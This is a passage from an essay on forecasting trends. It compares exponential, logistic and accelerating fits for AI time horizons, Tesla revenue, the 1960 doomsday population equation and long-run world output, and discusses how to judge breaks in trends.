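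The reason is probably how they measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives the latest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on GPT-5's original estimate of 138 minutes adds 190 to the sum of squared errors, while a forecast of zero for a model with a four-minute horizon adds only 16. Their result therefore depended mainly on the last few models, which lay on a straight line on an ordinary scale.

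On their measure, the S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison gave the S-curve an advantage, because they had fitted it to minimise this error and it has an extra adjustable value. They also calculated the errors on the same data they used for fitting. They acknowledge these problems and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to establish a forecast of their own.

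They also built a model to explain why a plateau might come. It treats a language model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and the boost it gets from training to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. In the fitted model, base ability has its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

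Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several logistic curves, spaced out in time, can grow rapidly through several inflection points before it levels off. Aircraft speed records have followed a similar pattern, with jets replacing propellers as each technology reached its limits. Their model predicts a plateau because it has no third curve after the one for reasoning. They do not address whether another breakthrough of that size will come.

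Later models already provide a strong test of the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 had a measured time horizon of 138 minutes two months after that point, so the fitted ceiling must be below about five hours. METR's newer tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it just under eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. Without the publicly available tasks, its result was 7 hours and 11 minutes, which would fit under the raised ceiling. But a few months later Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable.

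The model with two components also did badly. Because it followed METR's exponential closely until July, it would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly three hours. Even after a 55% adjustment for the new tasks, that is less than half the measured value. Progress did depart from METR's original exponential, as the paper had suggested it might, but upwards. The predicted plateau after July is harder to check because METR can no longer measure horizons well, though its later tasks showed some abilities still growing exponentially. The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

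### Using hard limits

Early data reveal little about the ceiling, so a forecaster usually has to get it from somewhere else. One example is the *AI 2027* forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the best model then scored about 0.6. When titotal fitted a logistic curve and let the data determine the ceiling, the curve implied that AI had almost reached its maximum. That was implausible, because a tenth of human attempts scored above about 1.22. Lifland and Jurkovic instead set the ceiling at 2.0 by judgment and forecast that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by about half a year, but titotal notes that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5.

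For quantities without a maximum score, the forecaster can look for something the trend cannot exceed and calculate when it would get there. If the quantity is now *y*, grows at a yearly rate *g* and cannot exceed *L*, constant growth must end within

ln(*L*/*y*) / ln(1 + *g*)

years. Take Steinhardt's example of Tesla. Its revenue was $53.8 billion in 2021, and half the American economy was then about $11.7 trillion. At 50% a year, Tesla would cover that distance in 13.3 years, so the trend had to break before 2035 unless the economy itself grew enormously.

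In *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Steinhardt guessed in early 2022 that Tesla's trend would last another five years. The table compares the trend from 2020 with Tesla's reported annual revenue, in billions of dollars.

| Year | 50% growth from 2020 | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 2021 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| 2022 | 71.0 | 81.5 |
| 2023 | 106 | 96.8 |
| 2024 | 160 | 97.7 |
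| 2025 | 239 | 94.8 |

The trend lasted about one more year. At the end of 2022 revenue was still ahead of it, and the yearly totals gave no sign that growth was about to stop. A stricter limit would not have helped much, since at 50% growth, a limit ten times lower brings the latest possible date forward by only 5.7 years, to 2029. A hard limit can rule out an extreme forecast for 2035, but Tesla's growth ended more than ten years before it would have reached the original limit.

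Limits are more informative when growth is fast enough to reach them soon. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A forecaster who thinks this revenue could never exceed $10 trillion would expect the trend to break by the middle of 2030. So growth at this constant rate cannot last much beyond the early 2030s unless the world economy also grows enormously.

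METR's time horizon has no such obvious maximum, but the resources that drive it do. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. The time horizon would then grow more slowly, though it would not necessarily level off. Steinhardt thinks an S-curve works best for quantities with a clear maximum, such as test accuracy, and that in many other cases growth continues at a slower pace.

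### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander thinks people are too quick to predict levelling off. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that every exponential trend must eventually flatten, but argues that this doesn't mean it will flatten soon. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level out, and they kept falling. Official forecasts of new solar power were wrong in the same way for years. His leading example is the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the first model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

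He would prefer to forecast from a good understanding of what causes a trend. Without one, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Suppose that we come across a trend at a random point in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case it has at least as long left as it has already lasted. More generally, if it has lasted *e* years, the chance that it lasts at least *r* more is

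*e*/(*e* + *r*).

Alexander's example is a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance that it will erupt within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

He dates the current trend in AI to 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old. The median forecast is another seven years, and the chance that the trend ends within two is 1 − 7/9 = 22%. He calls seven years the average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. The forecast is also very vague, with a 90% interval for the remaining life of about four months to 133 years.

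The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from its last change, and Ho and colleagues found that AI progress sped up in April 2024. If we extend the faster trend, it was only about two years old when Alexander wrote.

| Chance of lasting at least | Trend dating from 2019 | Trend dating from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more year | 88% | 67% |
| 2 more years | 78% | 50% |
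| 7 more years | 50% | 22% |
| 30 more years | 19% | 6% |

A forecaster who expects the 89-day doubling time to last seven more years is therefore combining the recent slope with the age of the longer trend. The AI Futures Project cites the same rule of thumb to justify extending METR's trend for a few years but not for thirty.

The assumption that we meet a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to start forecasting a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. Alexander's examples don't correct for this, since he chose cases where forecasters had predicted levelling off too early. Tesla is an example on the other side. Farmer and Lafond's more systematic test on technology costs gives the rule some support, since trends fitted to only five yearly changes showed no significant bias for the next 11 years. But their choice of technologies favoured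 trends that had lasted.

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will stop short of some worrying level should either offer a model of the causes or accept Lindy's law as the default. That seems fair when someone forecasts levelling off in the next year or two without giving a cause. Ge and colleagues did offer a model, however, and the objection to it is that it assumes no further breakthroughs. Someone who expects chip production or investment to run short also has a cause in mind, and the age of the trend then matters much less than the size of the shortage.

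Lindy's law also can't be used to predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when a trend ends. AI's earlier trend ended in 2024 because progress sped up. A forecaster who gives the current trend a 50% chance of ending within two years still has to divide that probability between faster and slower growth.

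## The accelerating trend in world population and output

Forecasters have fitted accelerating curves to much longer data series than any in AI. In 1960, three researchers in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department fitted one to world population since the time of Christ. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The forecast was good for more than thirty years, and the reason it later failed also matters for forecasts of economic growth.

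### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people may be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so it might grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, as in the equation for accelerating growth given earlier. The solution is

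*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*,

where *N* is the number of people, *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date of infinity, and *K* and *k* are constants. They fitted the curve to 24 published estimates of world population and got

- *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- *K* = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- *k* = 0.990 ± 0.009.

The exponent *k* is 1/*B*, so *B* was about 1.01 and the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. In any year the growth rate is *k* divided by the number of years left, and the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 times the years left, but its formula gives 0.50.) On this curve, the population was growing 1.5% a year in 1960, with 67 years left, and would take 34 years to double. By 2000 it would be growing 3.7% a year and would take less than 14 years to double.

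The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by only 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten, since they had to extend the record by only 4%. Measuring the extension in years makes it look much safer than it was, because on their curve the population had doubled just under five times between AD 0 and 1958 and would double five more times by late 2024.

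The margin of 5.5 years also covers only the scatter around this particular curve. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the constants, and notes that a curve that reaches infinity around 2100, with a *k* of 1.17, fits reasonably well too.

A limit on space would hardly have changed the forecast. If everyone needs a square metre of land to stand on, the curve reaches that limit only 11 hours before it reaches infinity. A limit on the growth rate would have been much more useful. Few countries have ever had more than about 50 births a year per thousand people, and with 50 births and only 10 deaths per thousand, a population grows 4% a year. The curve's growth rate passes 4% in 2002, so a forecaster in 1960 could have worked out that the curve had to fail by about then, some 25 years before the predicted doomsday.

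The forecast was conditional. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed conditions including no nuclear war and an unlimited supply of food. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population constant by cutting the average family to just over two children. It mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion.

### How long the forecast held

The table compares the curve with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures for 1990, 2000 and 2026 appear in Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992), an article by Wyman, and Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026). Those for 1975 and 2020 are United Nations estimates.

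| Year | Curve | Actual | Curve compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% below |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% below |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% below |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% above |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times as high |
| 2026 | over 200 | 8.3 | about 25 times as high |

The actual population was above the curve for more than three decades. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the curve in 1994. The curve overtook it soon afterwards. Even if the date when the curve reaches infinity were moved 5.5 years later and nothing else changed, the curve would have given 14.8 billion people for 2020, almost twice the real number.

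Someone watching the population's growth rate could have noticed the trend break more than a decade before someone watching the total. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew about 2.1% a year and the curve 1.7%. Between 1975 and 1990 the population grew 1.7% a year and the curve 2.3%. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 follow-up in Science, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead of the curve that year, but it was growing well under 2% a year, while the curve was growing about 2.5%.

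The curve nevertheless did better than many professional forecasts of its time. In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the equation in *Science*. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found that it had consistently been more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Earlier projections had been even less accurate. Wyman reports that world population grew three and a half times as fast as the demographers Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis had projected in their mid-1940s figures for the year 2000.

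By the late 1990s the demographers had the better forecast. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) described a study finding that the population, then 5.8 billion, might reach 10.6 billion in 80 years but would probably never double again. The United Nations now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The doomsday curve was about 7% above the actual population in 1997, but it would have doubled by 2012.

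### Why growth accelerated, and why it stopped

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration. A larger population produces more useful ideas, since anyone may have one, and everyone can use them. With better ideas, people can grow more food on the same land. The extra food supports more people, who have still more ideas.

A simplified version of his model shows why this loop produces accelerating growth. With a fixed amount of land, output is

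*Y* = *A* × *P*^*α*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is the population, and *α* is between 0 and 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is *A* × *P*^(*α* − 1). Suppose that the population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence level. Then a technology that is 10% better raises the population by more than 10%. If *α* is 0.5, it raises it by 21%. In general,

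growth rate of *P* = growth rate of *A* / (1 − *α*).

Kremer then assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, *c* × *P*. Substituting this gives a population growth rate of *c* × *P*/(1 − *α*), so growth accelerates with a *B* of 1, almost the value von Foerster and colleagues had found.

Kremer also supported his theory by comparing isolated regions, which did not require fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the theory well, but there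 are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

The loop broke at the step where more output leads to more people. As families became richer they had fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. The world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two. Pielke attributes the fall to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Governments played some part, most obviously in China, but most families made the change without anything like the "peoplo-stat" that von Foerster proposed for controlling population. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

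Rich countries had already gone through much of this transition by 1960, so a forecaster could have known about it. But Notestein, who had helped develop the theory of the demographic transition, still made a projection that was far too low, largely because death rates in poor countries fell faster than he expected. An accelerating curve that used no theory of birth rates was more accurate than his projection for decades, but then its predictions became absurdly high within a few years.

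The end of the loop also changes the forecast for output. In Kremer's equation, technology grows at the rate *c* × *P*, so if the population levels off, technology grows at a constant percentage rate. Growth would be slower still if new ideas become harder to find. Some economists think AI could make growth accelerate again by supplying ideas without more people.

### One accelerating curve for output

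In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated the gaps between it and the data as separate errors. Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation. A shock that raises output in one century also raises the growth rate in the next, so its effects can last a very long time. He then chose the constants that made the observed history most probable.

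Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, which means each doubling takes 32% less time than the one before. The model produces a range of possible futures, and in the median one output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable over the long run than the steady growth of recent decades suggests, though he did not believe output would become infinite.

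The 2047 date needs some care because the fitted curve was already growing much faster than the economy when he made the projection. By the earlier formula for the time to infinity, a curve with a *B* of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, twice the actual rate. If we keep his *B* but start from actual growth of 3% in 2026, the curve reaches infinity in 2087.

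The last half-century is also hard to reconcile with any curve of this kind. World output has more than quadrupled since 1970, so with a *B* of 0.55 the growth rate should have more than doubled. Instead it fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3%. Roodman's model allows for long runs of bad luck, so the slowdown does not refute it, but the demographic transition explains the slowdown much better than luck does.

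### A series of constant-growth periods

The economist Robin Hanson found in 2000 that estimates of world output over two million years could instead fit a few periods of constant growth, each much faster than the last. In one of his fits, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and every 909 years once they farmed. In the industrial period it would eventually double every 6.3 years. In this account, the growth rate rises during the switch from one period to the next and stays roughly constant within each period.

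A switch of this kind can look exactly like accelerating growth. Suppose a farming economy produces 99 units and grows 0.1% a year, while a new industrial sector produces 1 unit and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Farming | Industry | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 109 | 19 | 129 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 121 | 369 | 490 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 134 | 7,098 | 7,232 | 2.9% |

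Neither sector's growth rate ever rises, and the total never grows faster than 3%. But between years 100 and 200 the growth rate of the total rises about as fast as the total itself, so a forecaster would estimate a *B* of about 1.1 and expect the total to become infinite around year 240.

On Hanson's reading, the growth rate could still change, because a new period might begin. The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew 144 times as fast as the farming economy. If growth sped up by a similar multiple again, the doubling time of output would fall from 6.3 years to between nine and 16 days. Hunting and farming each lasted for eight or nine doublings of output, and world output has doubled roughly seven times since 1820, so the next period could begin this century if the pattern holds.

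Hanson's forecast rests on only two transitions. The industrial part of the fit has also been inaccurate so far. It implies that output doubles every 6.3 years, or grows nearly 12% a year, but actual growth is 3%. At that rate, output doubles every 23 years, and Hanson's multiples would give a new doubling time of five to eight weeks. Hanson considered the forecast only weakly supported.

### How much the early data can show

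Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in a 2020 essay that the early data are too poor to show that growth accelerated smoothly. Historians have had to infer the world's population in 5000 BC from scattered evidence, and estimates of early output mostly come from multiplying such population figures by an assumed income per person close to subsistence.

Estimates of the world's population in AD 1 are uncertain, ranging from about 170 million to 300 million or more. The doomsday curve gives 95 million. Common estimates for other dates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 500 million in 1650.

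| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1650 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 300 million | 0.04% | 0.03% |

Growth speeds up under the lower estimate and slows down under the higher one. Both are compatible with much faster growth after the Industrial Revolution, but only the lower one supports the view that growth was already accelerating before then.

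Garfinkel also collected research that uses radiocarbon dates to trace early populations. It suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, more like Hanson's periods than a single curve. Garfinkel himself favoured a third explanation, that growth within each era may have been irregular, with a rough upper limit that farming and then industry raised.

Work published since then partly supports him. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the growth rate was close to constant at first, with a doubling time of roughly 2,000 years, and then gradually began to rise. Growth did not switch to a curve like the doomsday equation, with infinity in 2030, until around 1700. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), a longer account of this work,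 estimates that the number of people added each year quadrupled around 1693. On this evidence, the 1960 paper's curve was nearly right for only three of the twenty centuries it was applied to.

Yakovenko then replaces the curve with one that peaks in 2030, about half a century before the United Nations expects population to peak. His date comes from the shape of the new curve, so it deserves the same caution as the old one.

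Birchenall's retrospective also shows how the choice of fit period can mislead a forecaster. According to Nautilus, someone in 200 BC who extended the trend since the invention of farming would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

Roodman replied under Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that growth might have accelerated in episodes, and noted that his own model had trouble predicting the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. But he objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, as in Kremer's model. Any *B* above 0 produces accelerating growth and a singularity, so evidence that *B* is not 1 doesn't settle whether growth tends to accelerate.

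That is mathematically correct, but whether the singularity matters to a forecaster today depends on the size of *B*. The next table starts from growth of 3% a year in 2026.

| *B* | Years to infinity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 2059 |
| 0.55 | 61 | 2087 |
| 0.45 | 74 | 2100 |
| 0.1 | 333 | 2359 |

If *B* were 0.1, growth in this century would be almost impossible to distinguish from constant growth. Evidence that *B* is well below 1 therefore weakens the case for explosive growth soon, even if it does not show that *B* is zero.

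Roodman also complained that people in this debate rarely say how they measure a good fit. Any curve fits if the forecaster can dismiss every gap between the curve and the data as error. A better test is whether the errors look random. If an S-curve predicts almost no growth after 1950 and the population keeps rising, the errors after 1950 all have the same sign, which suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Another participant noted that a model with three separate growth rates has more constants to adjust than a single curve, so it should have to fit better to be equally believable. These are good reasons to prefer an explicit model, but such a model cannot correct population figures that may be wrong by a factor of two.

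### Growth by constant amounts

Roodman and Hanson both assume that growth is naturally described in percentages. The economist Thomas Philippon questioned this in 2022 with data on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He found that productivity in the United States since the Second World War, and in many other countries, had grown by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. He interprets this as new ideas adding to the stock of knowledge instead of multiplying it.

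If an index of productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate is 2% in the first year, 1% after 50 years and 0.67% after 100. Someone who expects a constant percentage will keep reporting a slowdown, although the yearly gain never changes. This is a simple explanation for decades of complaints about slow productivity growth in rich countries.

Philippon's data are far better than the estimates for ancient times, but they cover a much shorter period. He also found that the yearly gain occasionally jumped, as it did in the United States around the 1930s. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, could still amount to accelerating growth over many centuries. His finding is therefore most reliable for forecasting the next few decades, provided no new jump occurs.

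### Forecasts for this century

The table shows world output under these rules, assuming it is 100 in 2026, grows 3% in the first year, and has no further change in its causes.

| Rule | 2035 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly amount | 127 | 172 | 247 | 322 |
| Constant percentage | 130 | 203 | 426 | 891 |
| Accelerating, *B* = 0.55 | 133 | 246 | 1,810 | infinite from 2087 |

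The first row simplifies by applying Philippon's rule directly to output. His finding concerns productivity, and output also depends on the number of workers and the amount of capital, so it could grow somewhat faster than the row shows. Hanson's reading follows the second row until a new period begins. Output would then double every nine to 16 days, growing a thousandfold in three to five months. Garfinkel's reading gives no forecast for 2100. It removes most of the support that ancient history seemed to give the third row, leaving the forecaster with the modern data.

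Those data favour the first two rows, since the world's growth rate has not risen for half a century. Roodman would still give the accelerating curve some weight. In his model the expected value of future output is infinite, so adding even a tiny share of that model to a conventional forecast makes the combined average infinite too. That average is useless for planning, because it comes entirely from the part of the curve that cannot be true. It is easier to accept his more modest conclusion that very large changes deserve a higher probability than a line through recent decades implies.

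New figures for world output will not soon show which of the three rules is most accurate. The highest forecast for 2035 in the table is only 5% above the lowest, and a single deep recession could lower output by more than that.

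## Judging whether a change in causes has started a new trend

The doomsday equation failed after families began to have fewer children. In 1960, signs of this change were visible in rich countries' birth rates but not in population totals. A forecaster who suspects a trend break can likewise examine the trend's causes instead of waiting for the series itself to change.

### Checking the drivers

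The forecaster can do this in four steps:

1. List the drivers and work out how they combine.
2. Ask which of them are changing in kind, for example because a new method has appeared or a resource has run short.
3. Estimate how much of the trend's slope each driver supplies.
4. Choose, before the data arrive, an early sign that would confirm a break.

Each driver's share of growth is easy to estimate for effective computing power, the quantity in the biological anchors forecast, because its drivers multiply. Effective computing power grew about 10.7-fold a year, as algorithms became three times as efficient and computing power grew about 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms accounted for ln 3 / ln 10.7, or 46%, of the slope. The next table shows the effect of changing one driver at a time.

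| Change | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7-fold | 3.5 months |
| Computing power only doubles each year | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Computing power stops growing | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| A new driver adds a doubling each year | 21-fold | 2.7 months |

This calculation assumes that the drivers do not depend on one another, but they probably do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, if computing power stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too, instead of continuing at threefold a year.

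A driver can run out, a new one can appear, and a feedback loop can start or stop. Each of these changes looks different on a logarithmic chart.

| Change | Effect on the line | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| A driver runs out | Becomes less steep | The driver's own growth slows |
| A new driver gives a single boost | Steps up, then returns to its old slope | Nearly everyone has adopted the new method |
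| A new driver keeps growing | Becomes steeper but stays straight | Systems without the new driver stay on the old line |
| A feedback loop starts | Keeps getting steeper | Growth speeds up although outside inputs do not |
| A feedback loop stops | Stops getting steeper and may flatten | Output rises without raising the inputs it used to raise |

The demographic transition is an example of the last row, since incomes kept rising while birth rates fell. The first few data points after a change rarely show which row applies, because a single boost, a lasting new driver and a feedback loop all begin with faster growth.

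### The direction of causal forces

Even a crude judgment about causes can improve a forecast. Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, asked only which way the causes of a series pushed it. Growth forces push it up whatever the recent trend, as when a firm works to sell more of a product, and decay forces push it down, as with the cost of making a technical product. Opposing forces resist movement in either direction, as when a company runs down excess stock or orders more when stock is low. Regressing forces pull a series towards an average, and supporting forces push it further the way it is already moving.

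Armstrong's rule, which comes from this work, is to forecast no change when a trend runs opposite to the direction its causes would push it. Armstrong and Collopy tested the rule on 126 series from the first M-competition, 20 of which had such trends. For forecasts six years ahead, assuming no change had a median error of 11.9%, compared with 19.9% for a smoothing method that extended the trend. On four other data sets, including US Navy staffing and Chinese epidemics, the rule cut errors by about 17% for the next period and 43% for the longest forecasts.

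The gain across all series was smaller because most trends agreed with their causes. Only about a fifth of the trends in the economic data were contrary, so following the rule would have cut the average error by less than 4% one year ahead and almost 9% six years ahead. Causal information also helped only when the causes were clear. In 25 series where Armstrong and Collopy were unsure or disagreed about the causes, using it made forecasts slightly worse, though the difference could have been due to chance.

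The rule doesn't help much with the main dispute about AI. AI's abilities are trending upwards and the causes push them the same way, so a forecaster who follows the rule will extend the trend, but she still won't know whether to make it steeper.

A forecaster can learn more by splitting a series into parts with different causes. To forecast road deaths, for example, she can extend miles driven, which tend to grow, and deaths per mile, which tend to fall as cars and roads improve, and then multiply the two. Armstrong and Green report that this approach cut errors by two-thirds in five series that clearly suited it and by half in four that partly suited it.

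### Forecasting after a sudden shift

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, identify sudden, unexpected changes in the average level or growth rate of a series as the main reason economic forecasts fail. Political, legal and technological changes can cause these shifts, which are usually easier to understand afterwards than at the time.

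Forecasters often can't avoid missing the shift once, but many models repeat the error because they are built on the assumption that the economy will return to its old path. After a lasting fall, they keep forecasting a recovery. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry plot successive two-year forecasts of American output around the recession that began in late 2007. The forecasts were repeatedly too high until the recession had almost reached its lowest point.

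In a stable world, a model with the right causes would forecast better. After a shift, a crude rule that adapts quickly can do better than a model that was correct until then, as Castle and Hendry found for British output from 2008 to 2012. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model has the causes right, and a failed forecast doesn't prove the model wrong about them.

A forecaster can adapt by adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast, which brings it back in line with the data, or by relying on recent growth. The drawback of both methods is that the forecaster will sometimes react to a change that does not last. Suppose an economy has long grown 3% a year and growth falls to 1%, either permanently or for a single year. The table gives the average squared error over five years, starting with the year of the fall.

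| Forecast of next year's growth | Lasting fall | One-year fall |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Last year's rate | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average of the last four years | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average of the first two forecasts | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The last two rows are never the best, but they avoid the worst result in both cases. This fits Castle and Hendry's simulations, in which averaging an economic model, a fast-adapting rule and a very simple statistical model often came close to the most accurate method. But nothing in the table helps with the first year. As Castle and Hendry point out, no known method can protect a forecast against a shift that happens after the forecast is made.

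A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can sometimes predict a change that would otherwise be a surprise. Clements and Hendry note that whether a break has occurred depends partly on the model. Someone extending the trend in total population saw a break in the late twentieth century, but a model that included family size could have treated the slowdown as the expected result of smaller families.

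### How often technologies jump

Knowing how common breaks in trends are helps a forecaster judge whether a new cause has produced one. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped far ahead of their past trend and measured each jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to get there. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events across 37 trends that each clearly added more than a century of ordinary progress.

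AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found that 20 of 38 trends had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. These counts include some cases where the departure from the old trend was less clear. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%.

These proportions are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts (2015) chose trends that it suspected of containing jumps. It describes the result as a loose upper bound. The proportions also cover the whole length of each trend, not a single year. AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of its trends. If each trend covered a century, the chance of such a jump would be about 0.4% a year.

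The 2024 speed-up in AI was gradual and much smaller than the jumps that AI Impacts counts. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year and a half of faster progress put AI about a year and a half ahead of its old trend, whereas AI Impacts requires ten years. The counts are therefore more useful for judging whether AI might suddenly leap ahead than for judging whether the slope of its trend has changed.

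### When to overrule the formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified exception in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on factors such as his age and personality. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone sensible would ignore its prediction.

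The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because it is an observed fact, it directly affects the outcome, and the formula leaves it out. Most reasons for overruling a trend are weaker. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 research review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula usually did worse than the formula alone, because they saw too many exceptions.

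Business forecasters have a better record, at least when they make large adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust a statistical program's forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because staff made them for a definite reason such as a promotion, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests the staff were too optimistic.

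These were mostly forecasts for the coming weeks or months, so the staff soon found out whether they were right. Someone adjusting a ten-year forecast of AI doesn't get such quick feedback. The research still suggests leaving a trend alone unless there is a specific reason for a substantial change.

### The case for trusting the bare trend

Some forecasters would give the trend more weight than any account of what drives it. A list of drivers includes only the known ones. When one nears its limit, people who profit from the trend look for a replacement, which nobody can list in advance. Forecasters who study drivers therefore tend to see the obstacles more clearly than the ways around them, and they predict too many slowdowns.

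Past cases give this view some support. Cotra estimated the drivers of effective computing power one by one, and the total was far too low. The S-curve model of METR's time horizons levelled off because it included no successor to reasoning training. The AI winters, when funding was low, hardly show in a graph of computer chess strength, although anyone tracking research budgets might have expected a slowdown.

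But people remember the trends that lasted, and no one has shown how often extending a trend without considering its causes gives the better forecast, across all the trends a forecaster might have chosen. Spain's economy grew more than 3% a year from the mid-1990s until 2007, and then took until about 2017 to regain its 2008 size. A forecaster who had looked into the causes of the growth would have found a building boom financed by debt.

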